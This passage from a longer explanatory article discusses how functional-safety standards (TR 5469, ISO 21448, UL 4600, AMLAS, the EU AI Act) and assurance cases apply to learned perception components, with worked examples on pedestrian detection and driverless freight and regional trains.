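Deep-learning models are likely to fall into Class II or III. The usage level determines what a company may do with them. A detector that triggers the brakes by itself has Usage Level A1, because it makes decisions within a safety function. At Level C, the learned part can affect the safety function only indirectly, for example when a learned driving system drives poorly and makes a separate emergency brake act more often. At Level D, the learned part can't affect the safety function, and existing standards suffice for every class. At all other levels, no accepted methods exist for Class III.

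This benefits engineers who rely on a simpler sensor for the emergency brake, but it helps less when the detector itself has to trigger the brake. Such a detector belongs in Class II if somebody can find methods that make it safe enough and in Class III if nobody can. An assessor therefore has to answer the main question, whether such methods exist, before using the classification.

The report contains no mandatory requirements. ISO and IEC are preparing a successor, the technical specification TS 22440, *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems*. Part 3, which consists of examples, was still a committee draft when its comment period closed on 11 April 2026. The British standards body BSI describes the series as a guide for people who develop safety-related systems, with the same scope as the original report.

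### Ladkin's objection

Ladkin argues that TR 5469 assumes a view of AI that doesn't fit some of AI's oldest safety-related uses. In the wording he quotes, a model stores knowledge and an algorithm queries it, for instance to make a prediction. He calls such a model an oracle. The algorithm is then much like an ordinary software library, so engineers can check it under IEC 61508.

His counterexample is a modified F-15 fighter that NASA flew in the early 2000s. A neural network helped control the aircraft so that the pilot could fly it normally even after it lost some control surfaces. The network was part of the controller and was not queried for predictions. Its output moved the control surfaces, so a wrong output could crash the aircraft.

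Unlike the wording Ladkin quotes, the published text defines "AI model" and distinguishes the model from its parameters instead of from an algorithm. A network in a controller has parameters like any other, so this answers part of his objection. But his conclusion still seems right for adaptive control because, except at Level D, the classification permits only components that finished learning during development, which excludes a controller that keeps learning in flight.

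Ladkin also suggests that, for a component that does work like an oracle, an assessor should ask which questions the rest of the system will put to it and whether its answers to them are accurate. The assessor is then checking correctness about the world, but only in the cases that matter for safety. He thinks this accuracy has to be established by experience and by comparison with expert judgements and outcomes.

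### Standards for particular industries

Other bodies have written documents for particular industries, or for assurance arguments in general:

| Document | Field | Main content | Standing |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO 21448 (2022) | Road vehicles | A search for conditions in which a vehicle causes harm although nothing has broken | Voluntary standard |
| ISO/PAS 8800 (2024) | Road vehicles | A safety argument built up from the choice of AI method to final validation | Voluntary specification |
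| ANSI/UL 4600 | Autonomous products, mainly road vehicles | A safety case covering hazards, operational domain and each step from sensing to action | Voluntary US standard |
| Learning assurance, from the EU aviation regulator EASA | Civil aviation | Evidence that developers have found and corrected errors in the data and training, and that the model works on new inputs | Guidance; consultation on formal rules opened in November 2025 |
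| ARP6983/ED-324 | Civil aviation | A joint US and European process for developing and certifying products with AI | Due in late 2024, still unreleased in January 2025 |
| AMLAS (2021) | Autonomous systems | Patterns for arguing that a learned component is safe, from requirements to deployment | Free guidance from the University of York |

None of these documents is a law, but a regulator or customer can require compliance with one. Ladkin notes that courts treat even purely informative documents as a guide to what the profession considers good practice.

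ISO 21448 comes closest to addressing the problem of learned mappings. IEC 61508 mainly covers parts that break and programs that depart from their specification. A detector that misses people in dark coats has neither fault, but ISO 21448 still treats the miss as a hazard.

### An assurance case for one detector

Most of these documents lead to an assurance case, which starts with a claim about safety, uses an argument to divide it into smaller claims, and attaches evidence to each. The format doesn't require the evidence to be a proof.

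Suppose a company wants to use a camera-based pedestrian detector for emergency braking in dry daylight on urban roads. It adopts the requirement that Borg and colleagues set for their simulated brake, that the detector miss at most 7% of pedestrians within 50 metres. A shortened case might look like this:

| Claim | Argument | Evidence | Left to judgement |
|---|---|---|---|
| The requirement is strict enough | The driver or a radar prevents most collisions after a miss | Hazard analysis, accident records | Whether 7% is acceptable |
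| The data cover the domain | Every listed condition appears in the data | Audit of the data against the list | Whether the list is complete |
| The detector meets the requirement | It passed a test on separate data | 50 misses among 1,000 pedestrians | Whether the test resembles real streets |
| The car computes the trained function | Engineers followed the usual software standards | Reviews, tests, perhaps proofs | Very little |
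| The car recognises unfamiliar images | A monitor rejects images unlike the training data | Tests of the monitor | Whether the tests included the right unfamiliar images |

If the 1,000 pedestrians are a random sample, 50 misses are sound evidence, at 95% confidence, that the miss rate is below 7%. Whether this evidence applies on the road depends on two of the other claims, which can't be settled by calculation.

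Borg and colleagues also rely on a monitor that detects unfamiliar images. Although their operational domain is very restricted, Zeller and Schnitzer write in *Assuring Safety of AI-based Systems* (2025) that the resulting argument is huge and that they can't tell whether it is complete or detailed enough.

Proof can still help within an assurance case. Cheng, Schuster and Burton (2021), in *Logically Sound Arguments for the Effectiveness of ML Safety Measures*, consider detectors that draw the box around a pedestrian slightly wrong, so that part of the person is outside it. They add a conservative processing step after the detector to compensate. One such step would be to enlarge the box, and a short calculation shows by how much. Measure the overlap α as the area that the detector's box shares with the true box, divided by the total area the two cover. If the detector's box has width w,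 the true box can stick out on either side by at most

w(1/α − 1).

If a box overlaps the true box by at least 0.8, adding a quarter of its width to each side and a quarter of its height to the top and bottom ensures that it contains the whole true box. A box 40 pixels wide, for example, needs 10 more pixels on each side.

The certainty depends on three further claims: that the detector drew a box at all, that the overlap is at least 0.8 on the street as well as in the tests, and that the "true" box was right. Readers can easily miss such conditions in a prose argument. Cheng and colleagues translated their own assurance case into statements for a theorem prover and found that the case lacked some claims it needed. They also found limits in a common rule for combining degrees of belief in different parts of an argument.

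### A driverless freight train

Driverless metros have run for decades on tracks closed to the public. On open track, a driverless train has to detect obstacles such as people, fallen trees and cars on level crossings. Peleska, Brüning and colleagues (2023) argue in *A Stochastic Approach to Classification Error Estimates in Convolutional Neural Networks* that authorities could already certify a driverless freight train that does this.

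Safety-critical train control in Europe must meet railway standards that give no guidance on verifying learned components. Peleska and colleagues therefore confine AI to perception. A conventional program with fixed rules decides when to brake, and engineers can certify it under the existing standards. Conventional signalling keeps other trains off the track. Only obstacle detection and similar perception functions would need the newer standards, UL 4600 and ISO 21448. The argument applies to speeds up to 120 km/h, because nobody has published reliable error rates for faster trains. Peleska and colleagues call their argument a thought experiment and think that nobody can yet give convincing assurance for driverless high-speed passenger trains.

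UL 4600 sets no numerical targets, so they take theirs from railway research: the system should overlook an obstacle less than once in 10 million hours. This corresponds to SIL 3. They accept it for freight because a collision would endanger fewer people than one with a passenger train. The calculation, which Gleirscher, Haxthausen and Peleska (2023) also present in *Probabilistic Risk Assessment of an Obstacle Detection System*, runs as follows:

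1. One camera channel overlooks 4% of obstacles. This is an assumption, in line with published error rates.
2. A module has two channels and overlooks an obstacle only if both do. If they fail independently, the probability is 0.04², or 0.0016.
3. The train meets an obstacle, or conditions that spoil the images, twice in 24 hours. One module then fails 2/24 × 0.0016 times per hour, or about 1.3 × 10⁻⁴, which is over a thousand times the target.
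4. The train has three modules and stops if they disagree, so all three have to overlook the obstacle. If they are independent too, the rate is 2/24 × 0.0016³, or about 3.4 × 10⁻¹⁰ per hour.

The result is about 300 times better than the target, even though each channel misses one obstacle in 25. Nearly all of the improvement comes from the assumption of independence. If one in 33,000 of each channel's misses had a cause that affects all six channels, those shared misses alone would produce 2/24 × 0.04 × 1/33,000, or about 10⁻⁷, failures per hour, which is the entire target.

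Peleska and colleagues propose testing whether two channels err independently, rather than assuming it. They would mark the pixels that led each channel to its answer and test statistically whether the two sets of pixels are related. They conclude that the channels err independently if, for example, one recognises a vehicle by its wheels and the other by its radiator grille. If the test finds a connection, engineers have to retrain or redesign the network. Fog or snow can blind every camera at once, but Peleska and colleagues expect at least one channel to detect this and stop the train.

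This would be a useful check for obvious duplication, but it doesn't justify the multiplication. Channels that succeed for different reasons can still share a cause of failure. For example, the wheels and grille of an unlit car on a crossing at night may both be invisible. A test on a few thousand images can't rule out a shared cause that produces one miss in 33,000. The case for the conventional part of the train is much stronger.

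### A driverless regional train

The German research project safe.trAIn built a safety argument for a passenger train on regional lines. The argument starts from a list of 22 "AI safety concerns", such as inaccurate labels or lack of robustness. For each relevant concern, the team derives more specific goals for the train, turns them into checkable requirements, and collects evidence. Schnitzer and colleagues illustrate this with a component that marks every pixel of a camera image as track or not track.

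A requirement usually needs a threshold, such as a maximum share of wrong labels. Zeller and Schnitzer report that engineers often can't determine how a given concern affects the safety of the whole train, so a group of railway, safety and AI experts has to choose the threshold.

For many concerns, the project found suitable methods. Four remained open:

- Nobody could show sufficiently that synthetic images are close enough to real ones.
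- The team lacked methods to identify the rare and difficult cases and show that the model handles them.
- The project did not address the model's uncertainty.
- It did not apply existing methods for detecting, during operation, that the inputs have changed.

The team also set aside the concern that the meaning of the categories might change over time, reasonably assuming that the human species will not change significantly during a regional train's service life.

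The open concerns are mostly about inputs that the training data represent poorly, where a learned mapping is hardest to trust. Zeller and Schnitzer acknowledge that the list may also be incomplete. An assessor can still use it to see which parts of the argument are missing and refuse approval until somebody supplies them.

The freight and regional projects also differ on how reliable detection has to be. According to Thomas and Conrad, safe.trAIn accepts detection failing on 1% of the occasions when the train needs it. The freight target, divided by the assumed two obstacles in 24 hours, allows about one miss in 830,000 obstacles, which is more than 8,000 times stricter. A team could support the looser target with about 300 independent tests without a miss, but would need 2.5 million for the stricter one.

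A 2013 EU regulation on railway risk lets a company justify its safety target by following accepted codes of practice, comparing its system with a similar one, or estimating the risk explicitly. Thomas and Conrad find that there is no accepted code for learned components and that existing driverless metros are too different to serve as a comparison.

Some people in the industry want to compare the system with a human driver. A simple assumption is that drivers make one error in 1,000 hours, but Thomas and Conrad cite an accident study in which drivers could avoid only 30% of collisions with obstacles even in good visibility, often because they could not see the obstacle in time to react. A system that misses 1% of obstacles looks very good by comparison, although it also needs time to brake.

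### The EU's AI Act

The AI Act, which the EU adopted in 2024, is a law, not a voluntary standard. Two of its articles on high-risk systems are directly relevant to learned mappings.

Article 10 requires training, validation and testing data to be relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, free of errors and complete for the intended purpose. Providers must look for gaps and possible biases in the data and take account of the setting in which people will use the system. The voluntary ISO/IEC 5259 standards offer ways to measure and manage these qualities, but providers still have to decide what counts as sufficiently representative.

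Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to have an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout their life. Providers must state the accuracy, and how they measured it, in the instructions for use. They must also make the system as resilient as possible to errors and faults, for instance with backup systems. The article sets no numerical limits and doesn't require a proof. A tumour detector that misses 5% of tumours could comply if that accuracy is "appropriate" and the provider states it in the instructions.

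These duties don't apply yet. An amendment that took effect on 27 July 2026 postponed the rules for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, as the National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026). The later date is for AI in products that already have their own EU safety laws, but the Act leaves cars, trains and aircraft to the rules for their own industries. Articles 10 and 15 therefore matter more for the tumour detector than for the pedestrian detector.

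### Process or correctness

To some extent, these regimes certify how people worked rather than whether the detector is right. A team can document every decision carefully and still train a detector that misses people in dark coats. Zeller and Schnitzer point out that ISO/PAS 8800 describes how to develop a safety argument but doesn't specify which safety requirements the AI must fulfil. They themselves address several concerns, such as poor design choices, through reviews and documentation.

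The usual reply is that software standards have always worked this way, since an assessor who approves a braking program also trusts that careful methods lead to good software.

The reply is historically correct, but several methods for conventional software, such as code review and proof, examine the finished program. The corresponding reviews of a learned mapping examine its data and training, and nobody can yet infer from these how the finished network will behave on a new kind of input. People also trust the older methods because of the long record of software built with them, whereas the methods for learned components have hardly any record.

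The National Academies' 2025 report treats much of this as unfinished research. It calls for better tools for specifying data, and for work on detecting unfamiliar inputs during operation and evaluating learned components for safety instead of average accuracy. It also calls for engineers who understand both machine learning and safety, since the two fields have developed largely separately.

The objection is weakest when the allowed miss rate is high. If a regulator accepts a 7% miss rate for a detector backed up by radar, or a 1% miss rate for a regional train, a team can measure the detector's performance directly, and the process mainly shows that the test was fair. A direct test would be very hard at the freight train's limit of one miss in 830,000 obstacles, and an assessor who approved the train would be accepting an argument that six camera channels almost never fail together.
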